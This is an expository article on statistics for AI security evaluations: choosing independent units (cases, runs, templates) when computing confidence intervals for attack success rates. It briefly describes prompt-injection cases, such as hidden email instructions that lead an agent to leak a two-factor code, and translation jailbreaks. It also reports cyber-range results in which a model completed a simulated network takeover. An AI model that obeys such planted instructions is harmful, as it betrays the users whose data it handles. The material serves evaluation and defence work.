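# Choosing independent units for confidence intervals in AI security and red-team evaluations

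## What an attack evaluation records and what a confidence interval claims

In a red-team evaluation, people or programs attack an AI system and record how often they get it to do something its developer or user does not want. Evaluators usually report this as a single percentage, the attack success rate (ASR). Many add a confidence interval, a range around the percentage that allows for chance variation, because other test cases, or the same cases run on another day, would have given a somewhat different figure. The width of the range depends on how many independent results the percentage is based on. That number is easy to get wrong because many results in an attack evaluation share a cause. For example, an evaluator who runs one test case 25 times has 25 results but may have learned little more than they did from the first run.

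### From a written case to a success rate

Two kinds of attack recur in this literature. A jailbreak gets a language model to comply with a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. A prompt injection targets an agent, which is a model that can use tools such as an email account or a command line. The attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page, and the agent may carry them out when it reads that content during a legitimate task.

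The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ran prompt-injection tests on agents built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) and described the method in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The evaluator writes a case, which pairs a legitimate task for the agent with a malicious one, such as sending a two-factor authentication code to a stranger. The evaluator then plants the attack text in data the agent will encounter and sets the agent to work on the legitimate task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

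A judge, which may be a person, a program or another language model, decides whether an attack succeeded. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, used two judges for most of the 41 cases in a public attack competition. In one case, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, while a spoofed marketing email tells the agent to mark a critical deadline message as read. A program checked whether the agent made the forbidden tool call, and a language model scored the agent's visible reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it kept the injection hidden. The attack counted as a success only if the program found the call and every score exceeded 7.

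The last step is to compute the ASR, which is the mean of the scores when each success counts as 1 and each failure as 0. But evaluators average over different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that most ASRs are shares of attack *goals*, such as "get the model to write a phishing site", even though the name suggests a share of attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write out the common version, in which a goal counts as met if any one of several responses passes the judge. Dziemian and colleagues instead divide successes by all attempts.

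An ASR is nearly impossible to interpret without a stated level, because the rate can differ greatly between levels. In the competition, attackers succeeded in 8.5% of their attempts against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro but broke it at least once on all 37 cases in the final count. Against Claude Opus 4.5, they succeeded in 0.5% of attempts and broke it at least once on 13 of the 37 cases.

### The levels of the data

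An invented example makes the levels concrete. An evaluator writes 40 prompt-injection cases and runs an agent 25 times on each. That yields 1,000 transcripts, and the judge marks 200 of them as successful attacks. (CAISI used a similar design on a smaller scale, with five malicious tasks and 25 attempts at each.) The results sit in a hierarchy:

| Level | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
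| Case family | Cases made from the same template, source text or scenario | Unknown: anywhere from 1 to 40 |
| Case | One test situation | 40 |
| Run | One execution of the system on one case | 25 per case, 1,000 in all |
| Transcript | The full record of one run | 1,000 |
| Action | One step inside a transcript, such as a tool call | Usually several per transcript |

Names for these levels vary between papers. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) uses "scenario" for a set of tools with a starting environment, "instance" for a task within it, and "sample" for one attempt, whose record holds the agent's actions, the states of the environment and any exchanges with the user. CAISI uses "scenario" for one pairing of a legitimate task with a malicious one, which is a case in the table above, and treats it as the fundamental unit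 of the evaluation. Anyone comparing sample sizes across papers has to check which level each paper counts.

The ASR per transcript in the example is 200/1,000, or 20%, but this figure doesn't show how the successes were spread over the cases. The attack might have worked every time on eight cases and never on the other 32, or five times on each of the 40. If the evaluator counted a case as broken after a single success, the ASR would be 20% under the first pattern and 100% under the second. The two patterns also provide very different amounts of evidence.

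### Coverage, independence and the standard error

The 20% ASR observed in those 1,000 transcripts is useful mainly as an estimate of the rate in some target population. Chouldechova and colleagues compare an ASR to the survival rate in a medical trial, which doctors observe in the enrolled patients and use to estimate the rate among patients at large. The target here could be the 40 cases themselves or all cases like them, and the two need different intervals. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* draws this distinction for benchmarks in general. In this example, the evaluator wants to know how often the attack works on prompt-injection cases of this sort, so the target is all such cases.

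A different draw of cases, or fresh runs, would have given a different percentage. Sampling error is the difference between the estimate and the true rate that results from this chance variation. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure designed to account for sampling error. If the whole study were repeated many times, with newly drawn cases and new runs each time, about 95% of the intervals from a sound procedure would contain the true rate. This share is the procedure's coverage. Nobody can tell from a single interval whether it contains the true rate. If the procedure makes intervals too narrow, coverage falls below 95%, perhaps far below, and readers can't detect this from the interval itself.

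The usual ingredient is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate over those imagined repeats. For a share p of successes among n results it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives this formula for yes/no scores and forms the 95% interval as the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The formula holds when the results are independent draws from the population. Two results are independent if learning one doesn't change the probability of the other.

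Independence enters at a definite point in the algebra. A single yes/no result with success probability p has variance p(1 − p). The variance of an average of n such results is

p(1 − p)/n + (2/n²) × (the sum of the covariances over all pairs of results)

where the covariance of a pair is positive if the two tend to agree. For independent results every covariance is zero, the second term vanishes, and the square root of what remains is the standard error above. With positive covariances the second term stays, and the simple formula understates the error.

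In the example, the simple formula with n = 1,000 gives a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/1,000) = 0.0126. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 2.5 percentage points, so the interval is 17.5% to 22.5%. This is the pooled interval, which treats every transcript as an independent result.

Two refinements are standard for independent yes/no results because the plus-or-minus formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. For example, after no successes in 40 independent cases, the formula gives 0% ± 0%.

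- The Wilson interval contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error computed at the candidate rate. *Automating Deception* (2025), a study of multi-turn jailbreaks, uses it because it suits success rates close to either extreme.
- The Clopper-Pearson interval comes from exact binomial probabilities. It guarantees coverage of at least 95%, and the price is that it is often wider than necessary.

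For 0 successes in 40 cases, both methods give an upper limit of about 8.8%. For 200 in 1,000, both give an interval from about 17.6% to 22.6%, nearly the same range as the simple formula gives. Neither accounts for dependence between cases, which calls for intervals designed for clustered data.

### Why the pooled interval is suspect

Once a case is fixed, 25 runs of it can be as independent as coin tosses, and Milletarì and Kundu build their model on that assumption. But the evaluator is making a claim about cases in general, and for that claim the runs are not independent, because they share whatever makes that case easy or hard.

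In their small example, a population contains two tasks. An evaluator draws the first with probability 75%, and the agent succeeds on it 20% of the time. The evaluator draws the second with probability 25%, and the agent succeeds on it 80% of the time. The chance of success on a randomly drawn task is 35%. If the first run succeeds, it becomes more likely that the evaluator drew the second, easier task, and the chance that another run of the same task succeeds rises to about 54%. The two runs are therefore not independent evidence about the population.

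In the 40-case example, there are 300 pairs of runs within each case, or 12,000 in all, and the pooled formula assumes that every pair has zero covariance. If the attack always works on eight cases and never on the other 32, the first run of each case determines the result, and the other 960 runs add no information. The pooled interval then treats 40 independent observations as 1,000. At the opposite extreme, where the attack has the same 20% chance of succeeding on any run of any case, the pooled interval is correct. Real evaluations fall between these extremes, and the intraclass correlation measures where.

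The limited evidence available suggests that repeated runs often agree. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, reports eight baseline runs on each of 128 tasks. The agent solved 83 tasks in none of the runs and 10 in all eight, so the runs disagreed on only 35. Those were coding tasks, not attacks. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), which tests attacks on agents, ran the same 60 cases three times, and in 27 of 30 categories the number of successful attacks varied by at most one. This also suggests that runs agree, but it is weaker evidence because a category's total can stay the same while the outcomes of individual cases change.

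Miller rules out pooling repeated answers because several answers to one question violate the assumption of independent draws. Some benchmark authors already follow this rule. *EpiBench* (2026), a test of agents on epigenomics analysis, averages three attempts at each problem and computes its intervals over the problems. The same reasoning applies to turns within a task. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) scores individual turns of long data-analysis tasks but computes its intervals by resampling whole tasks, because turns from one task are not independent. The reasoning may also apply to groups of related cases. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents' memory, resamples cases instead of single queries on the grounds that the cases come from shared semantic families. If several cases do share a family, that is an argument for treating the family as the unit.

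Even a large evaluation can have fewer independent results than its confidence interval implies. Dziemian and colleagues report an ASR of 4.82% for tool-using agents, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. The simple formula gives that width for roughly 90,000 independent results. But the competition had 464 attackers and at most 18 tool-use cases, and an attacker who found a trick that worked on one model could reuse it on another. The results are therefore unlto amount to 90,000 independent pieces of evidence, at least for a claim about attackers or cases beyond the ones in the competition.

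### What the interval leaves out

Even with the right count, an ordinary confidence interval covers only sampling error, and a bad judge can introduce a much larger error. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a harmful request into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. The attacks succeeded in 144 of 150 trials (96.0%) when the judge was a program that looked for refusal phrases, but in only 4 of 150 (2.7%) when the judge was a language model that scored whether the reply answered the request. An ordinary interval around 96.0% would not include 2.7%. On one of the three models, 31 of 50 replies had merely translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor any help.

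Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic. If a judge recognises a share TPR of true successes and wrongly flags a share FPR of failures, then a true success rate α produces an expected ASR of

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose the judge in the 40-case example catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 10% of failures. An observed ASR of 20% then corresponds to a true rate of 12.5%, well outside the pooled interval. Running each case another thousand times would narrow the interval but leave it centered on the wrong rate. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red-teaming as measurement, recommends intervals that account for both judge error and sampling error. The standard formulas above account only for sampling error.

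Cases that misrepresent the target population do similar harm. In a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts filed under political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy if answered, seven borderline and two clearly harmless. A model that answers the harmless ones raises its ASR without doing anything unsafe. More attempts do not help here either, because they "cannot correct an unrepresentative task mix", as Milletarì and Kundu put it.

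## The claim decides the unit: these test cases or all cases like them

Suppose an engineer and a buyer read the results of the 40-case prompt-injection test. The engineer wants to know how often the attack works on those 40 cases, which his team reruns before every release. The buyer wants to know how often attacks of this sort will work once the agent starts reading her company's email. They need different confidence intervals, even though both start with the same 1,000 transcripts and the same 20%. Every run is a separate piece of evidence for the engineer, but repeated runs of one case are not separate evidence for the buyer, because she is asking about cases that nobody has written yet.

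This means that no unit is independent in the abstract, and the evaluator has to name the target population before counting anything.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

NIST AI 800-3, a statistical report published in February 2026, calls the two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed items in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance on all potential items similar to them. In an attack evaluation, the ASR takes the place of accuracy. The engineer wants the benchmark ASR, and the buyer wants the generalized ASR.

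NIST tested 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). The same plain average of the scores can estimate both benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which covers all questions like them. According to NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the study, the intervals on GPQA-Diamond were wider for generalized accuracy because they also account for how the questions were selected. The choice between the two can change a conclusion, since some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

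NIST also checked the formula that most evaluators use, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. The formula gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but much too wide intervals for benchmark accuracy. An evaluator can therefore report intervals that are too wide as well as too narrow.

### Two sources of variance

Let K be the number of cases and m the number of runs per case. Each case has a true success rate θ, the share of runs that would succeed if the case were rerun endlessly. Milletarì and Kundu derive the variance of the overall average in two steps, and Miller gets the same result for exam-style questions with several answers each.

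First, hold the cases fixed and repeat only the runs. One run of a case has variance θ(1 − θ), and the average of m independent runs has variance θ(1 − θ)/m. Averaging over K cases divides this by K again. If the within-case variance is the mean of θ(1 − θ) over the cases, the result is

within-case variance / (K × m)

Next, draw new cases. Even an evaluator who knew every θ exactly would get a different average from each draw, because some draws contain more easy cases than others. If the draws are independent, and the between-case variance is the variance of θ across the population, this contributes

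between-case variance / K

The law of total variance allows the two to be added:

Var(ASR) = between-case variance / K + within-case variance / (K × m)

The first term comes from the covariances that the simple formula leaves out. Two runs of the same randomly drawn case have a covariance equal to the between-case variance, and runs of different cases have zero covariance.

The engineer's cases stay the same, so only the within-case term counts for him. That term shrinks as the total number of runs, K × m, grows, so his units are runs. For the buyer, both terms count, and increasing m shrinks only the within-case term. Her units are cases, because however many runs the evaluator adds to each case, the variance can't fall below the between-case variance divided by K.

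Suppose the attack has an 80% chance of succeeding on each of ten of the 40 cases and no chance on the other 30, and that the wider population has the same mix. The expected result is 200 successes in 1,000 runs. The between-case variance is 0.12 and the within-case variance is 0.04. The table gives the margin of a 95% interval (1.96 standard errors, in percentage points) for this design and some alternatives.

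| Cases × runs per case | Transcripts | Margin for these cases | Margin for all such cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 1 | 40 | 6.2 | 12.4 |
| 40 × 25 | 1,000 | 1.2 | 10.8 |
| 40 × 1,000 | 40,000 | 0.2 | 10.7 |
| 200 × 5 | 1,000 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

The original design gives the engineer an interval of 18.8% to 21.2% and the buyer one of 9.2% to 30.8%. The pooled interval, with a margin of 2.5 points, is wrong for both because it is about twice as wide as the engineer's and less than a quarter as wide as the buyer's. The design effect measures the error for the buyer. Another 39,000 transcripts on the same 40 cases would barely narrow the buyer's interval. Spreading the original 1,000 transcripts over 200 cases would cut the buyer's margin by more than half without any more runs, but it would require writing 160 more cases.

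The first row explains NIST's finding about the usual formula. With one run per case, the spread of the scores contains both kinds of variance, and the evaluator can't separate them without running some cases at least twice. The formula therefore gives the 12.4-point margin, which is right for the buyer but twice as wide as it should be for the engineer.

Milletarì and Kundu show the same thing on simulated data. They gave 20 tasks success rates drawn evenly between 0 and 1 and simulated up to 100 runs of each. At 20 runs per task, the average success rate was 48.25%. Its standard error was about 2.0 points as an estimate for those 20 tasks and 7.3 points as an estimate for the population they came from. Treating all 400 runs as separate tasks gave 2.5 points. As they added runs, this pooled standard error kept shrinking, while the standard error for the population levelled off.

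How soon extra runs stop being useful depends on how the variance divides between the two terms. Miller works this out for questions whose difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, where the within-case variance is twice the between-case variance. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the total variance by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. The cut can never exceed two thirds. In the 80%-or-nothing example above, most of the variance lies between cases, so reruns can remove at most a quarter of the total.

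Two tasks can have the same average score but differ in how much results vary between questions and between reruns of the same question. NIST found two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%, one made up of word problems about simple tables and the other about whether logical statements are valid. The models' results were more consistent across reruns of a single table question, but varied more from one table question to another. An evaluator who wanted to estimate performance on all such questions would gain more from new questions on the table task, and relatively more from reruns on the logic task.

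The same reasoning applies to the settings that tasks come from. Milletarì and Kundu report results for the open-weight model Qwen-3.8-27b on about 500 tasks from five business settings, such as car insurance and retail. Its average success rate ranged from 46% in consulting services to 64% in retail. From their figures, the standard error of the overall average is about 1.5 points if the claim covers only those five settings. If the claim covers business settings in general, the standard error is about 3.3 points because there are then only five units. That estimate is also imprecise, since it relies on the spread among just five units. A claim about language models in general would need another term for the variation between models.

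### One cyber range, ten attempts

The distinction is clearest when there is only one case. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or programs practise attacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called "The Last Ones", in which an attack on a corporate network takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

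If the ten attempts were independent runs, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval for 3 successes in 10 is about 7% to 65%. This wide interval covers only how often this version of the model, with AISI's budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, would finish this one range. For a claim about corporate networks in general, K is 1, so the formula divides the between-case variance by 1. We can't estimate that variance from one range, because doing so requires at least two cases, and more attempts on the same range wouldn't help. If the model had finished 3,000 of 10,000 attempts, the interval for "The Last Ones" would narrow to about 29% to 31%, but we still couldn't calculate an interval for other networks.

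AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", shows how risky the extension would be. It simulates an attack on operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment, and the model never completed it in the April tests. AISI cautions that this doesn't show the model is weak at such attacks, because it got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, also from AISI, reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. The exact interval for 6 of 10 is about 26% to 88%, and it again applies to only one range and one version of the model.

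Some claims need no interval. AISI concluded from the April result that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it has access to them. That is a claim about what the model can do, and a single genuine success establishes it for the network tested. Whether it applies to other networks depends on how closely they resemble the range, which is a matter of engineering judgement. AISI says the range was an easier target than many real networks because it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

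AISI leaves out the ranges when it estimates how long a task models can complete, because it has only two. It instead uses a larger suite of shorter, self-contained hacking tasks and computes its intervals by resampling both tasks and runs, so the intervals include variance from both. It is also unusually careful to state what it is estimating. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, in AISI's setup and with 2.5 million tokens per task, succeeds 80% of the time on hacking tasks that would take an expert 16 minutes, provided that the tasks resemble those in the suite.

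Even this suite has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the observed within-case variance is zero and further runs would add almost nothing. But if the six were a random draw from hacking tasks of that length, the exact interval for the share that the model solves reliably would still run from about 54% to 100%. AISI likewise notes that a bigger sample might include long tasks that models find harder or easier.

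### Clark's fallacy

Psychologists debated this question fifty years ago. In a typical language experiment, participants respond to a list of words that the experimenter has chosen. Researchers would treat the participants as a sample of people but treat the words as fixed, as though the list contained every word of interest, and then draw conclusions about language in general. Clark (1973), in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, argued that words differ from one another just as people do, so a result that holds across participants may still be an accident of the word list. In his illustration, two researchers test the same hypothesis with different words and reach opposite, statistically significant conclusions, each of which may be correct for the words tested.

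Cases in an attack evaluation correspond to Clark's words, and repeated runs correspond roughly to his participants. Adding runs makes the result for a set of cases more precise but adds no cases, just as adding participants makes the result for a word list more precise but adds no words.

The damage this mistake can do depends on how much the words differ. Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, used computer simulation to measure how often the standard tests would report an effect where none existed. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for sampling of only participants, or only words, could exceed their intended false-alarm rate by a factor of at least ten. Tests that allowed for both were very conservative when words differed little, so they would often miss real effects. Treating cases as a sample can therefore make real effects harder to detect,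 though this is partly due to a poorly chosen test. The two-term formula adjusts to how much cases differ, because its first term is zero when all cases have the same success rate.

### Cases that nobody sampled

The main objection to this is that red-teamers don't sample their cases from a population. They write them by hand, copy them from earlier work or keep the ones that looked interesting. There is no list of all prompt injections from which to pick 40 at random, and only the cases themselves define the population of "cases like these". If no one drew a sample, it's unclear what variation between samples could mean. On this view, only the engineer's interval is legitimate.

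The objection is factually correct. Clark's critics raised it too, noting that experimenters seldom choose words at random and often match their word lists for difficulty. But matching helps by removing differences between two lists that a researcher is comparing. A single ASR is measured on only one set of test cases, so that defence doesn't apply.

One reply is to keep the wider population and say openly that it is an assumption. Miller calls his population of questions "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". Milletarì and Kundu describe independent draws from a population as "a modeling assumption, not a guarantee", and add that deliberately selected or related tasks may require a different model. The buyer's interval then means that if the 40 cases were as good as a random draw from the attacks she will face, the rate for those attacks would plausibly lie between 9% and 31%. Hand-picking the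 cases could make the real error far larger than the interval indicates, or smaller if, for instance, the red-teamers took care to cover every type of attack.

The danger is greatest when cases differ a lot. If the attack had a 20% chance on every possible case, any selection would give the right answer. But in the worked example's population, the attack has an 80% chance on a quarter of cases and none on the rest. Suppose a red-teamer tries many of these cases and keeps 40 on which the attack worked. When she evaluates the attack on those 40, she will measure an ASR of about 80%, four times the true rate. Her results will also barely vary between cases, so even the correct formula will give a margin of only about 2.5 points. A reader could detect the problem only from a description of how she chose the cases.

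Careful judgement may not be enough to produce a balanced set, either. NIST found only a weak relationship between the difficulty labels that question writers had given to GPQA-Diamond items and how hard the items were for the 22 models. An evaluator who mixes "easy" and "hard" attacks by eye may be balancing labels that have little to do with how hard the attacks are for the system under test. Milletarì and Kundu give a reason to expect this mismatch. A task's success rate depends on the agent and the judge as well as the task, so the same 40 cases can be a balanced mix for one agent and an unbalanced one for another.

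The other reply is to accept the objection and restrict the claim to the fixed set. This requires no assumption about where the cases came from, and it's the right choice for a team that reruns the same cases to check each release. But few readers outside the team care about those 40 cases for their own sake. Reporting the interval of 18.8% to 21.2% and then writing that the agent "resists 80% of prompt injections" is Clark's fallacy, even if the methods section describes the items as fixed.

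Sometimes an evaluator can avoid the choice by creating a population to sample from. She could write or generate 400 cases, draw 40 at random and run only those. The interval would then apply to all 400 without assuming that hand-picked cases are representative, and it would be slightly narrower than the formula gives because the sample includes a tenth of the population. It wouldn't apply to attacks unlike any of the 400, but readers could inspect the full list and judge how much of the real threat it represents.

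The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust a wide interval reported without its assumption, but it doesn't justify using a narrow interval to support the broad claim. With hand-picked cases, the evaluator in the example can defend either of these claims: "On these 40 cases, the attack succeeded in 20% of runs (95% interval 18.8% to 21.2%)", or "On cases like these, if our 40 can stand for a random draw, we estimate a success rate of 20% (95% interval 9% to 31%)".

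## How to tell whether two results are independent

The buyer's interval of 9% to 31% is based on 40 cases, which is right only if each case is a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the red-teamer wrote eight malicious emails and made five versions of each by changing the sender's name and the sum of money. An agent that falls for one version will probably fall for the other four, so the buyer has closer to eight pieces of evidence than 40. She couldn't discover this from a results file that lists only case numbers, so she would have to ask how the red-teamer produced the cases.

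### Sampled units and measured units

In 1984 the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert used the term pseudoreplication for the mistake of running a statistical test as though repeated measurements of the same few units were independent repeats of a treatment. For example, an ecologist might add fertiliser to one pond, leave another alone and take 50 water samples from each. She would have 100 measurements but only two ponds, and the ponds may have differed before she started.

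*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies one of Hurlbert's categories, "sacrificial" pseudoreplication, to model evaluation. In this error, an experiment has several units, but the analyst pools the repeated measurements from each one as if they were further units. The pooled interval for the 1,000 transcripts is an example.

To count independent results, a researcher has to separate the units she sampled or assigned from the units she only measured. Lazic and colleagues (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, call these the experimental unit and the observational unit. If she injects ten mice with a drug and examines 200 cells from each, she has 2,000 observational units, but N is 10 because she gave the drug to mice, not to individual cells.

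The same 1,000 transcripts can have a different N depending on what the evaluator randomized. Suppose she wants to know whether a filter blocks prompt injections. She picks 20 of the 40 cases at random, turns the filter on for those, and runs every case 25 times. Because she assigned the filter to cases, each group has 20 units, even though it contains 500 transcripts. If she had instead randomly turned the filter on or off before each run, the runs would be the units for estimating the filter's effect on those 40 cases.

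Most attack evaluations, however, involve no random assignment. They measure one system on one set of cases, so the evaluator has to work out in some other way which results are independent.

### Independent given what?

Runs of one case in fresh conversations are independent once the case is fixed, but their results tend to agree if the evaluator drew the case at random, as in Milletarì and Kundu's two tasks. Statisticians call such runs conditionally independent given the case.

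Two results can agree because one influenced the other or because they share a cause, and the law of total covariance separates these reasons. Let X and Y be two results and let Z be whatever they have in common:

Cov(X, Y) = E[Cov(X, Y | Z)] + Cov(E[X | Z], E[Y | Z])

E[Cov(X, Y | Z)] measures any influence of one result on the other that remains after we fix Z, which is what they share. Cov(E[X | Z], E[Y | Z]) measures the effect of the shared cause, and it is positive if Z varies and moves both results the same way. For two fresh runs of one case, the first term is zero and the second is the between-case variance. For the engineer, whose cases never change, both terms are zero.

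Z can also be a template, a model, a judge or the day of the test, and what the claim holds fixed determines whether Z makes the results dependent. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, warns psychologists about this when they use language models in place of human participants. Repeated answers from one model in fresh conversations may be independent draws from that model's output. But they all come from the same parameters and training history, so treating 1,000 answers as 1,000 participants gives a confidence interval that is far too narrow. Answers within one conversation are even less independent, because each becomes part of the model's input for the next.

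### A test with three questions

An evaluator can put any proposed unit to this test:

- Did someone draw or assign each unit separately?
- Could the outcome of one unit affect the outcome of another?
- Do the units share a cause that would vary in the target population?

The evaluator can count the units separately if the answers are yes, no and no. Otherwise, the evaluator moves up a level, for example from steps to runs or from cases to templates, and asks the same questions again.

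The question about drawing is the easiest to answer because it concerns only what the evaluator did. But hand-written cases usually weren't drawn at all, so the evaluator has to rely mainly on the question about shared causes. That question concerns only causes that can vary. All 1,000 transcripts come from the same agent, which makes them alike, but the agent doesn't count as a shared cause here because the buyer's claim is about that agent alone, so it stays constant.

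### Near-copies of a case

A red-teamer may ask for the same phishing email in five different wordings. For a claim about harmful requests in general, the five count as one unit, because they share a request and new attacks will bring new requests. Averaging over the five wordings still reduces the risk that the result is a fluke of one wording, which running one wording five times would not do. Lin cites research in which trivial changes, such as extra spaces or different punctuation, moved a model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. If the claim is instead about one particular request, however an attacker phrases it, the wordings are the units.

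Translations work in much the same way. Didenko and colleagues tested 11 models on each item in both its original version and Russian. Their unit was the item, a short scenario with two defensible choices, so the translation gave them a second reading of each item rather than a new item. Likewise, an attacker who translates 50 harmful requests into ten languages has 500 prompts but only 50 requests. To make a claim about how well the attack works across languages in general, she has to treat each language as a unit, which gives her ten units no matter how many requests she translates.

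Prompts made by swapping nouns in one template are harder to judge, because how independent their results are depends on the nouns. In "How do I break into ___?", replacing one bank with another should change the model's response little, so the two prompts are close to copies. Replacing the bank with "my own car" may change the response a lot, so those two prompts carry more separate information, although they still share the template's effect on the model.

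Evaluators sometimes check that cases use different words to rule out near-copies, but this check can miss cases that test the same weakness. *MemForm* generated scenarios with a language model and rejected any whose description overlapped too much with one already accepted. The 235 accepted scenarios have an average pairwise word overlap of 0.11, on a scale from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words). But they all have the same plot, in which an action that is right under a narrow condition gets applied outside it. A model with a weakness for that plot would therefore fail on many of the scenarios.

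The 235 scenarios also show how the right unit can change within one paper. Each scenario yields several test cases, apparently at most one for each of five ways of corrupting an agent's memory, and a case may contain several queries. Judging by the published totals, the 522 multiple-choice queries in one of these five categories come from only 174 cases. *MemForm* resampled cases to avoid treating those queries as independent. This works well within a single category, because each case comes from a different scenario.

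When the team averages over the five categories, the cases may not be independent, because one scenario can contribute up to five of them. For the model GLM-5.2, the average success rate is 71.7%, with an interval from 68.8% to 74.3%. That interval is 5.5 points wide, which matches the width from combining the five separate intervals as if the categories were independent. If the categories' success rates were perfectly correlated across draws of scenarios, the interval would be about 12 points wide. The correct width is probably between these two, and resampling the 235 scenarios would give an estimate of it.

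In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models protect a would-be renter from housing scams. Their 300 conversations come from 20 rental settings, each with a fixed property, company and application process. For every setting, they wrote a legitimate version and four kinds of fraud, each in a suspicious, a neutral and a reassuring tone. Because the 15 conversations in a setting share so much, the researchers resampled whole settings with replacement, keeping each setting's conversations together, and recomputed the results 10,000 times.

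The choice of unit matters a great deal for some models. Llama 3.1 8B stepped in to protect the user in 58 of the 240 scam conversations, or 24.2%. The simple formula with n = 240 gives a confidence interval of 18.8% to 29.6%. Resampling the settings gives 13.3% to 37.1%, which is more than twice as wide, evidently because whether the model stepped in depended on the setting.

For GPT-4.1-mini, the interval is instead slightly narrower by setting than by conversation. The model stepped in 50.0% of the time, with an interval of 44.6% to 55.4% by setting and 43.7% to 56.3% by conversation. This is probably because every setting contains the same mix of frauds and tones. If a model reliably catches one kind of fraud and misses another, conversations within a setting will differ, but this won't make the settings differ from one another. Moving up a level therefore doesn't automatically widen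 the interval, but makes it reflect how much the members of a group agree.

### Steps and reruns

Steps within an agent's run are usually not independent. An agent that opens a malicious attachment at one step will read its contents at the next, so the outcome of the first step affects the outcome of the second. The steps also share a task, a website and whatever else makes the run easy or hard.

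Two results can be dependent because they share a cause, even when neither affects the other. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a simple classifier to read the internal activations of a model that operates websites and flag the steps at which a prompt injection was present. They replayed recorded tasks and gave the model the correct history at every step in place of its own earlier actions, so a mistake at one step couldn't carry over to the next. But steps from one recording still involve the same task and often similar screens, so Li and colleagues treat them as dependent.

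The researchers score the classifier by how often it ranks an attacked step above a clean one. For each type of injection, 20 attacked steps and about 200 clean ones give roughly 4,000 pairs to compare. All of these pairs come from 20 recordings, so there are far fewer independent units than pairs, and the researchers resample the recordings. They caution that with so few recordings, an interval such as 0.327 to 0.647, where 0.5 means guessing, can't distinguish no effect from a moderate one.

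Even the recordings aren't fully independent. For each type of injection, Li and colleagues used just 15 combinations of attack text and position across 80 recordings, so two recordings may give the same result because they contain the same attack. They acknowledge that their intervals leave out the uncertainty from this small pool of attacks and from training the classifier. The intervals apply to new recordings with the same classifier and pool of attacks, and a claim about new attack texts would need a larger pool.

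Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses when it picks each next word. At temperature zero, it should always pick the most probable word, so in principle 25 runs of a case are one run copied 25 times. In practice, the runs can differ. Didenko and colleagues report that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran one large model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct outputs. All 1,000 outputs became identical once the lab used software whose results don't depend on how a server groups incoming requests.

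Neither version gives the buyer more cases. Temperature zero can even make her position worse by increasing the variance between questions, which reruns can't remove. Suppose, as Miller does, that a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if its chance was above one half and always gets it wrong otherwise, so the variance triples to 1/4. The engineer's runs on his 40 cases would agree almost perfectly at temperature zero, but that is useful only if his product also runs at temperature zero.

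Evaluators should also check that a rerun generates new responses. In one of *MemForm*'s side experiments, the software could return a stored response to a repeated input, so counting every response as a new run could have counted the same output twice. *MemForm* therefore describes the matching results as a check that two set-ups were equivalent, not as an independent replication.

### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

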